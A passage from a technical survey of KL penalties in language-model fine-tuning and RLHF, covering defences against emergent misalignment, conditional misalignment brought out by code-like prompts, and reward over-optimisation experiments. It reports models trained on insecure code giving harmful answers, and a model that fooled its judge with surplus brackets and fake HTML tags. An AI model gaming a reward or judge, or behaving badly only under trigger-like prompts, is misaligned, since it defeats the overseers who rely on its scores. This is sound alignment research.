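Here p_top is the old model's probability for its most likely token and p_correct its probability for the correct one. Suppose the old model gives "cat" 60%, "dog" 30% and "fish" 10%, the correct token is "dog", and m is 0.25. Then a is 0.42, and the target is 34.6% "cat", 59.6% "dog" and 5.8% "fish". "Cat" is still six times as likely as "fish". Of all distributions that give "dog" 59.6%, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the old prediction, 0.19 nats. The target in ordinary SFT, 100% "dog", is 1.20 nats away. If the old model's most likely token was already correct, minifinetuning raises its probability by m, up to 100%.

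Minifinetuning amounts to a KL penalty whose weight changes from token to token and is smaller where the old model was confidently wrong. This is because adding λ · D(π0‖π) to the ordinary SFT loss has the same effect as training on a mixed target with a = 1/(1 + λ). In the example, λ would be 1.36.

Belcak and colleagues trained small language models on about four million tokens of medical, legal or mathematical text. They measured perplexity on the new subject and on general web text. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. These are the results for a model with 1.1 billion parameters.

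| Method | Fall in perplexity, legal text | Rise, general text | Fall, medical text | Rise, general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16.9% | 0.9% | 9.3% | 0.7% |
| LoRA | 9.8% | 1.3% | 8.2% | 1.6% |
| Minifinetuning | 13.6% | 0.3% | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| Replay | 14.5% | 0.1% | 8.4% | 0.1% |

LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning here and, contrary to its reputation, forgot more. Replay did best, but half of every batch was general text, so the model was trained on the kind of text used to measure forgetting. Minifinetuning did nearly as well without general text. Forgetting was mild in all cases, though perplexity does not always reveal losses such as the arithmetic failures of Baldelli and colleagues' models.

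### A harder test

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user led to harmful answers on questions unrelated to programming. These included suggestions to use violence to make quick money and arguments for eradicating humanity. They called this emergent misalignment. It is a severe test for any method of limiting change, because narrow training data produce broad and dangerous side effects.

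Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defences that a company could build into a fine-tuning service. They used four datasets of 6,000 examples each: insecure code and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each dataset with LoRA, then asked it eight general questions in three formats. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Answers that scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence counted as misaligned.

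Without a defence, 4% of answers were misaligned after the code training and 20% to 26% after the other three. The defences were:

- a KL penalty towards the original model, computed on the training examples themselves;
- LDIFS, which penalises changes in the model's internal vectors;
- a persona vector, which adds an "evil" direction to the internal activations during training, so that the weights have less reason to learn it;
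- inoculation, which puts "You are an evil, malicious assistant" in the prompt during training and removes it afterwards;
- interleaving, which mixes in 5% ordinary helpful examples, chosen either at random or because deliberately misaligned models predict them much worse than the original does.

The table shows averages over the four datasets. "Narrow behaviour kept" is the rate of harmful answers within the training subject, relative to the rate after training without a defence. It stands in for whatever a developer wants the model to learn. The last two columns give scores after training on harmless tasks. One is arithmetic in which symbols such as + and × swap meanings, and the other is answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers.

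| Defence | Broad misalignment removed | Narrow behaviour kept | Swapped symbols | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 30–38% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty | 92% | 49% | 0–1% | 44.6% |
| LDIFS | 2% | 101% | 29–38% | 39.5% |
| Persona vector | 97% | 53% | 32–39% | 48.8% |
| Inoculation | 42% | 93% | 34–38% | 43.0% |
| Random interleaving | 87% | 99% | 29–38% | 40.9% |
| Selected interleaving | 94% | 102% | 33–38% | 40.3% |

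Kaczér and colleagues recommend selected interleaving, and these figures support them. But they give little weight to KL's main strength, which is keeping general answers coherent. Training without a defence made 18% of general answers incoherent, up from 1% in the original model. The KL penalty kept this at 1%, compared with 13% for selected interleaving. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the KL penalty also removed more of the broad misalignment than selected interleaving did (93% against 87%), though it kept only 37% of the narrow behaviour. The overall ranking therefore understates KL's value to a developer who mainly wants to preserve the original model's behaviour.

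The KL penalty's failure on swapped symbols is still striking, because the model learned nothing. The direction of the penalty may be part of the reason. Kaczér and colleagues used D(π‖π0), which is much harsher than D(π0‖π) on tokens that the old model almost never produced. At their setting of λ = 0.1, a per-token penalty of D(π0‖π) would still give every correct token a target probability of at least 91%. With D(π‖π0), a correct token that the old model produced one time in a million has a target of about 69%, and five such tokens in a row come out right only 15% of the time. The Faroese result shows that the penalty doesn't always block new learning.

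The defences also had different effects under reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics rose from 66% to 91% both with no defence and with random interleaving, and to 88% with a KL weight of 0.1. It fell to 61% with a KL weight of 1, and to 38% with the persona vector at the strength used above.

### Choosing the prompts for the KL term

A KL term on the training examples penalises the behaviour that the developer is trying to teach. How much this interferes with the training depends on the data. For insecure code, a weight of 0.03 removed 87% of the broad misalignment and left the narrow behaviour almost unchanged. For legal advice, the same weight removed only 27% of the broad misalignment. Raising it to 0.1 removed 88%, but also removed more than half of the narrow behaviour.

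A developer can instead compute the KL term on other prompts, where they want no change. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tried this in *Selective Generalization*. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and compared ways to preserve its general behaviour, each using about 300 helpful, harmless answers. Mixing these answers into the training data slightly worsened general behaviour. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The two best trade-offs came from a KL penalty on the same answers and from DPO on pairs of good and bad answers.

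One reader of the post was understandably surprised by the size of this gap. If the old model wrote the good answers, the average loss from mixing them in is D(π0‖π) plus a constant, so both methods should push the model in the same direction. They probably differ in how much information each example provides. Mixing supplies one token at each position, and a model can memorise 300 answers without preserving much else, whereas the KL term compares the two models' probabilities for every possible token.

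The protection still depended on the choice of prompts. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues taught a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, using examples in which the user was always right. The model got better at mathematics but also began agreeing with users who were wrong. To counter this, they used examples of the assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities. A KL penalty helped, as did keeping the model's internal vectors steady, but the best results came from removing the part of each update that conflicted with these corrective examples. Results varied a lot between runs. Only corrections about common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with mistakes about them, so a developer has to predict fairly well where the damage will appear.

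### Why the narrow solution is hard to keep

Anna Soligo and colleagues reached a similar result in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). They used a KL term on prompts from other subjects to train a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved well elsewhere, and this worked better than mixing in good answers. A narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it. According to Kaczér and colleagues, a small amount of further training without the KL term was enough to make the misalignment spread again.

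Soligo and colleagues' explanation is that the general solution is more stable than the other one and needs a smaller change in the weights to learn the bad advice.

A toy model shows why these go together. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad medical advice is 2g + m, where the weight g affects all subjects and the weight m affects only medicine. Its tendency to give bad advice on other subjects is then 2g. The smallest change that brings the medical tendency to 1 is g = 0.4 and m = 0.2, which also brings the tendency on every other subject to 0.8. The narrow solution, g = 0 and m = 1, is a change more than twice as large. A KL term on other subjects can hold g at zero. Without that term, the next step that strengthens the bad advice moves g twice as far as m.

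Something like g seems to exist in real models. OpenAI found a feature in GPT-4o's internal activations that became notably more active after training on incorrect answers than after training on correct ones. In earlier work that Kaczér and colleagues cite, steering such features during generation removed around 85% of general misalignment. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* applies the idea during training by removing chosen directions from the model's internal activations, so that fine-tuning can't use them. This needs no extra data.

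Changing the learning-rate schedule does not seem to be enough to preserve good behaviour on general questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell. Among runs that learned the advice equally well, they found none that behaved clearly better on general questions.

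A company that controls all of a model's training would need to keep the KL term in every later stage that could reinforce the same behaviour. If the model's weights are public, anyone who continues the training can leave the term out.

### Misalignment that standard questions miss

Interleaving ordinary examples can leave misalignment that appears mainly when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but 22% were when the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Another model, trained on poisonous recipes for fish and safe recipes for everything else, behaved well except when a question mentioned fishing or the sea. Fine-tuning on 10,000 good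 examples *after* the insecure code also left misalignment that code-like prompts could bring out.

This makes the 94% figure for selected interleaving less reassuring, since good examples can teach a model when to behave well instead of removing the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test a KL penalty. A penalty computed on ordinary chat prompts could well have the same gap, because it doesn't measure changes on prompts that look like the bad training data. A penalty on the training examples does cover those prompts, but it also suppresses what the model is meant to learn from them.

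Small details of the data, such as the length of the answers, also affect the results. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The model recovered within 40 good examples and then resisted the second round of bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the second round of bad advice worked.

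### How far to trust the rates

Misalignment rates depend on how researchers score the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored existing answers from Kaczér and colleagues' legal model. The misalignment rate was 42% if a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned and 27% if it didn't. When they instead averaged the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, as Kaczér and colleagues do, the rate was 33% either way. Kaczér and colleagues report 25% for the same model, apparently because they divide by all answers, while Gupta and colleagues divide by only the coherent ones. These scoring differences affect comparisons between studies more than comparisons of defences within one study.

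Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd data. After training on unpopular tastes in art and music, 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned, and after training on factual answers about manure and stool samples, 4.5% were. Kaczér and colleagues found about the same rate for insecure code, so their result could be due mostly to the data being unfamiliar rather than to the code being insecure. Unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation for their other three datasets, which contain bad legal, medical and security advice. Training on that advice made at least 20% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 0.3% for good advice in the same fields.

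A single rate can also hide what has changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Their score is the fraction of the possible deterioration that occurred, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, and Qwen3.8's score may be low because its unusual architecture limited the adapter's effect.

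Scores on the usual eight questions tracked the overall size of the change well but often didn't show which kind of misbehaviour had changed. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave a score of zero on these questions, averaged over the eight models, yet discrimination rose by 0.18 on the new scale. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of misbehaviour, most often deception. Kaczér and colleagues judged their defences on those eight questions, so a model that a KL penalty or interleaving had apparently repaired could still be more deceptive than the original.

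## Experiments on reward over-optimisation

In RLHF, the KL penalty helps preserve the old model's behaviour, but it is also meant to limit reward over-optimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. The reward model is trained on a limited number of human comparisons, so it rates some answers too highly, and training that maximises its score makes those answers more common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for including the penalty.

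### The old model as a region where the reward is reliable

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers that the old model wrote, so it tends to be most accurate on answers like those. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, express the role of KL with a standard inequality. If h(x) is the size of the reward model's error on answer x, then for every λ > 0

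E_π[h] ≤ (1/λ) · (D(π‖π0) + log E_π0[exp(λh)])

The last term depends only on the old model, so only the KL divergence grows during training. Suppose the reward model is wrong by 10 points on one in 1,000 of the old model's answers and exact on the rest. Its average error is 0.01 on the old model's answers, but can reach 2.2 on the answers of a model whose KL divergence from the old one is 1 nat.

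This argument gives no reason to preserve the old model's behaviour for its own sake. With a perfect reward there would be no errors to guard against, but a developer might still want to keep the model's tone or its knowledge of history. A developer who only wants a reliable reward can also collect new comparisons on the new model's answers and then let the new model move further from the old one, which does nothing to preserve the old behaviour.

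A KL penalty is a crude protection against over-optimisation because it does not depend on where the reward is wrong. *GARDO* (2025) points out, for image generators, that the penalty does not correct a reward that wrongly ranks two outputs to which the reference model assigns equal probability.

Staying close to the old model can do harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training with automatically checked answers, where some passing answers are exploits rather than real solutions. Exploits and real solutions earn the same reward, so the penalised optimum keeps them in the old model's proportions. In one setting, training had made exploits a smaller share of passing answers than they were in the old model. Raising β to 0.3 undid this improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps only when the old model's mix of passing answers is better than the one training would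 otherwise reach.

### Gold and proxy reward models

Measuring over-optimisation directly would require people to judge answers throughout training, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

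The gold score typically rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This happened with both optimisation methods tested, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling.

### Best-of-n sampling and its KL divergence

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt from the old model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It doesn't require training the language model, and the KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the old model is easy to calculate.

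Let u be the share of the old model's answers that score lower than a given answer. That answer wins if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1), and any of the n samples could be the winner. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the answer's probability by n · u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the winning answers, log n + (n − 1) · E[log u]. For winners, the average of log u is −1/n, so

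D(π‖π0) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 1.84 nats, and for n = 1,000 it is only 5.9 nats. The calculation assumes that no two samples have the same score. Ties and repeated answers make the true divergence smaller, so for a real language model the formula is an upper bound. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, best-of-n changes nothing and the divergence is zero.

Best-of-n is also nearly KL-minimal. The best of 16 answers by proxy score is, on average, at the 94th percentile of the old model's answers. Exponential tilting reaches the same average percentile with the smallest possible KL divergence from the old model, 1.833 nats, compared with 1.835 for best-of-16.

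Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Without a KL penalty, the divergence under reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. They conclude that KL is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise, because a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

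### The over-optimisation curves

Within each method, the gold score followed a simple curve. With d = √D(π‖π0), the fitted formulas for the change in gold score are

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The constant a describes the early gains, and b how strongly over-optimisation reduces them. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. If the formulas continue to hold, the gain falls to zero when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-n, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, then found that it held up to 10 nats.

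Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. The KL at which the gold score peaked hardly changed with the size of the language model, though a model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score.

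Independent noise in the proxy can't explain a fall in the gold score unless the noise is heavy-tailed. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the fall on errors that get worse as answers become less like those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure, the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL fitted about as well, so the evidence for this exact formula is weaker than the evidence for the rise and fall.

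### Is the penalty any better than stopping early?

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they added one and varied its weight, the penalised models had higher proxy scores at any given KL divergence, as they should under a KL-minimal method, but no measurable advantage in gold score. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, so its effect was "akin to early stopping".

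They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which already slows the growth of KL by limiting how far each update moves the model from a recent version of itself.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result from training Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a judge built on Qwen3-14B, with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. Models trained with KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all exploited the Qwen3-14B judge to about the same degree.

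*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that a KL penalty discourages useful changes along with harmful ones, because it controls how far the model moves but not in which direction. On a summarisation task with the small model Pythia 1B, stronger penalties kept the model closer to its starting point. A method that suppressed updates only where the reward model seemed unreliable reached a higher peak gold score than any of the KL penalties.

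### How much KL the reward data can support

If the penalty is a way of choosing where to stop, the right stopping point should depend on how much the reward model knows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a deliberately simple model. Each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt, then

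gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{D(π‖π0), log(1 + 2pM)})

M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and they give no information about any others. The best of N independent normal draws is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, which limits the gain from finding the best of the compared answers. Once the developer has found it, extra KL adds no further gain. The useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by about 2.3 nats.

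They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, each trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, this peak followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. A plain log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990. The pattern held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting.

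The close fit is a little surprising, because a real reward model is meant to generalise from the answers it has seen to those it hasn't. The theory also doesn't specify p, so a developer can use it to work out how the budget should grow but not how large it should be. And Aouad and colleagues only reweighted or selected samples from a fixed model. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses KL much less efficiently, so its budget could be quite different.

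Collecting new comparisons during training should also help. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to k rounds, each with a fresh reward model and an equal share of the distance d. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is b · d · log k higher than with a single round. They expected this to fail beyond some number of rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the gains began to level off after three. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust choice, though it left less freedom to optimise.

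### Resetting the reference model

Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current one and continue training. The tilting formula predicts exactly what this should do. If the first stage reaches its optimum, the new model is proportional to π0 · exp(r/β). Using that as the reference for a second stage gives π0 · exp(2r/β), and after k stages the result is

π_k(x) ∝ π0(x) · exp(k · r(x)/β)

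This is the optimum for a single run with penalty weight β/k, so resetting should have the same effect as weakening the penalty.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resets do not have the same effect as a lower β. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In one comparison, they trained Pythia 1B either with β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps, or with β = 0.06 and no resets. The two runs should match after five stages, and their proxy rewards were similar, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold reward. The table shows how often the gold model preferred each trained model's summaries to the reference summaries.

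| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

No fixed β matched the resets on Pythia 1B. Lowering β in steps (β/2, β/3 and so on) while keeping the original reference model helped, but it still did worse than the resets, so a weaker penalty can't fully explain their advantage.

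Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to flat optima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward. They assume that true quality varies smoothly, so two summaries that mean nearly the same thing should get nearly the same score. If the proxy reward gives them very different scores, it must be wrong about at least one. A model at a sharp peak of the proxy reward is therefore likely to be exploiting an error. In each stage of the Pythia run, the gradient of the reward jumped after the reset, then shrank once the reward levelled off. As it shrank, the optimum became flatter and the reward model's error on the current answers fell, so the next stage began with a more accurate reward.

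The prediction that resets are equivalent to a smaller β holds only if each stage reaches its optimum, and earlier experiments showed that training can end up far from it. The results are good evidence that the path of training affects the true reward, but weaker evidence that flatness is the reason. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, an assumption that doesn't hold for text.

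### Gradient regularisation compared with a KL penalty

If flatness is what matters, a developer can train for it directly with gradient regularisation, which subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient from the training objective. In practice, the method computes the gradient, shifts the weights very slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference to steer towards flatter regions. In one experiment, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the more than seven seconds needed to generate the answers.

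Ackermann and colleagues compared it with KL penalties on Qwen2.5 models. For general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the results. For school mathematics, the reward came from either a rule that checked the answer or a small language model acting as judge. The figures are win rates for instructions and test accuracy for mathematics.

| Task and model size | Before | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
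|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

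The mathematics results clearly show that the KL penalty also limits reward over-optimisation. When the reward came from the rule, which is hard to fool, the penalty did not help, and it held the smaller model back. When the reward came from the judge, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without a penalty and reached 55.5% with one. In a similar run without the penalty, the smaller model learned to fool the judge by adding surplus brackets and made-up HTML tags.

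In the instruction experiments, Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training, and the KL penalty still added 4 to 9 points. This is further evidence that a penalty is not only a form of early stopping.

Gradient regularisation did best in every row, but the mathematics comparison is biased towards it because the researchers didn't tune the KL weight there and used a higher learning rate for gradient regularisation. They tuned both methods for the instruction task. When they repeated that experiment for the 1.5B model with new reward models, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty all three times, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Reference resets did better still with the most accurate reward model. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a proxy could have optima that are flat but wrong, in which case gradient regularisation might encourage exploitation.

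Gradient regularisation can replace the KL penalty as a guard against reward errors, but not as a way to preserve the model's other behaviour. It uses no reference model, so it doesn't favour the old model's style or knowledge over alternatives that earn the same reward. Resetting the reference model also weakens preservation, because each reset lets the model move further from where it began.

### Repairing the reward

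Wang and colleagues argue more generally against relying on a KL penalty, because a penalised model still maximises the same flawed reward, only within a smaller region. They call the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage but "does not repair the proxy itself".

Their alternative changes the reward. For each prompt, they allow the true rewards to differ from the measured ones by a total of up to δ across all answers. A model's regret is the gap between its true reward and that of the best possible model under the same true rewards. They look for the model with the smallest worst-case regret, an approach called distributionally robust regret optimisation.

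Suppose three answers have measured rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.2. With δ = 0.5, the solution gives them probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%. With δ = 2, it gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. The more a developer distrusts the reward, the more probability the solution shifts from the top answer to the others, starting with those whose rewards are closest to it. The solution doesn't depend on the old model's probabilities.

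In training, the method adds a bonus for answers that have a high measured reward but a low current probability. It also raises δ as the model's KL divergence from the original grows. The method uses this divergence as a measure of how unreliable the reward is, and the objective has no KL penalty.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with one reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the gold standard. These are some of their results, averaged over five runs. Each row describes the point where the gold reward peaked, and rewards are improvements over the original model.

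| Method | Gold reward | Proxy reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Optimising the worst possible reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Optimising the worst possible regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

The regret method reached the highest peak, at a smaller divergence than GRPO. Planning for the worst possible reward was too cautious and did worse than ordinary training. But none of these runs included a KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that correcting the reward works better than penalising KL. It shows only that the regret method beat the other methods tested on one small model. With all the methods, results could deteriorate if training went on too long, so a developer would still have to decide when to stop.

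### What a synthetic gold reward can show

A gold reward model lets researchers score every stage of training cheaply and consistently, so they can fit curves and compare dozens of settings. They can also vary causes of error, such as the size of the proxy or the amount of data, one at a time. These experiments show that over-optimisation occurs even when every label is correct by definition.

Gao and colleagues' experiments leave out errors in the labels themselves, such as when people sometimes prefer answers that only look good. Their example is a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to appear to grasp a ball. They say their design can't capture this source of over-optimisation, so the curves probably understate the problem in real RLHF.

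The gold and proxy models may also share mistakes. If both overrate long or confident answers, a fine-tuned model that produces such answers will seem to improve. The instruction results of Ackermann and colleagues have this weakness, since the same GPT model supplied the preferences and judged the outcome. Their mathematics results are more convincing because correctness doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but most chat requests can't be checked that way.

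Gao and colleagues also caution against extrapolating to more capable systems. They expect the curves may no longer hold for models that can manipulate the reward deliberately, which theirs could not. Most of the later experiments used language models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are far weaker than today's leading models.

A gold score measures only the quality that the reward was meant to capture, so a model at the peak of the gold-score curve can still have lost unrelated abilities. In Wang and colleagues' table, the peaks are 27 to 39 nats from the original model, far beyond the 2 nats at which Pinsker's inequality stops limiting how much the probability of any behaviour can change. Stopping at the peak may therefore be much too late for a developer who also wants to preserve the original model's other behaviour.

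## What published training recipes and deployed models show

Developers of widely used models change many things from one model to the next and seldom publish the comparison runs that would isolate the effect of a KL term. However, their technical reports do show which KL terms they use and why. The table lists some well-documented recipes. The last two rows come from DeepSeek's technical reports, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

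| Recipe | KL measured from | β | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | SFT model | 0.02 | Limits over-optimisation of the reward model |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Reference model, replaced every 400 steps | 0.001 | Balances exploration and stability |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (2025) | No KL term | – | Training works well without it |
| DAPO (2025) | No KL term | – | Long reasoning has to depart from the initial model |
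| Olmo 3 (2025) | No KL term | – | Allows less restricted updates |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Reference model | Varies by subject, weak or zero for mathematics | Better performance |
| DeepSeek-V4, final stage | More than ten specialist models | One weight per specialist | Merges their skills into one model |

### Reading the coefficients

InstructGPT's training subtracted a penalty from the reward at each token of a reply. The penalty was β · log [π(token)/π0(token)], where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, instead adds the penalty directly to the loss.

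The values of β aren't directly comparable, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half of the answers are right, so dividing by it doubles the reward signal. When 1% are right, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and the signal becomes about ten times as large. A fixed β therefore restrains the model less on harder prompts. The version in *DeepSeek-V3.2* doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the same β would be a stronger penalty there.

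The total KL penalty also grows with the length of the response. A 10,000-token solution that diverges by 0.01 nats per token has a total divergence of 100 nats. At β = 0.02, the penalty is 2 points of reward, twice the reward for a correct answer if rewards are 0 or 1. At β = 0.001, it is 0.1 points. A penalty coefficient that suited InstructGPT's short replies could therefore stop a model from learning to reason at length.

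### Why several reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

Wang and colleagues, who argued for repairing the reward instead of penalising KL, cite two of these recipes as evidence that training can succeed without the penalty. Open-Reasoner-Zero used ordinary PPO with rule-based rewards, and the DAPO paper argued that a large divergence from the initial model is acceptable if it supports better reasoning. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) adds that dropping the penalty saves memory. Computing the penalty requires running the reference model on every answer as well.

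These are good reasons for a developer who mainly wants correct answers. A rule that checks a final answer is harder to fool than a reward model, so there is less over-optimisation to prevent. But these reasons have little to do with preserving the model's tone or its knowledge of other subjects. Without a penalty, whether those survive depends on the tendency of on-policy training to stay close to the starting model. In the experiments on forgetting, this tendency helped but was not reliable.

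The Chinese company Moonshot AI used replay when training its 2025 model Kimi K2. During reinforcement learning, it added a supervised loss on hand-picked examples to keep the model from forgetting them.

Developers also keep KL penalties for stability. Large training runs often generate answers with a copy of the model several updates old, because waiting for the latest version would leave processors idle. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles, using answers generated by copies up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with a well-implemented one at β = 0.005. When the training data was up to date, a penalty wasn't needed for stability, and on a code-reasoning task the model did best without one.

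DeepSeek has moved towards using KL as the main objective. For V3.2, it trained reasoning, tool use and human preferences in a single reinforcement learning stage, partly to avoid the forgetting that comes with separate stages. For V4, it replaced that stage with on-policy distillation. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The final model then wrote its own answers, and training minimised

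Σ w_i · D(π‖π_i)

where π_i is specialist i and w_i its weight. The aim is for the model to learn from whichever specialist suits the task.

Matching the final model to the specialists preserves their behaviour, not the behaviour of the model they came from. If reinforcement learning has made the mathematics specialist curt, a final model that matches it closely will also give curt answers to mathematics questions.

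### KL to the reference and KL to the latest model

Many recipes limit the distance from a second model, the version from a few updates earlier. PPO and GRPO do this by clipping. They divide a token's probability under the current model by its probability under the model that generated the answer. Once this ratio has moved too far in the direction that training favours, the token stops contributing to the update. Other recipes use an explicit KL term. The training of Kimi k1.5, an earlier Moonshot AI model, penalised KL from the model at the start of each round.

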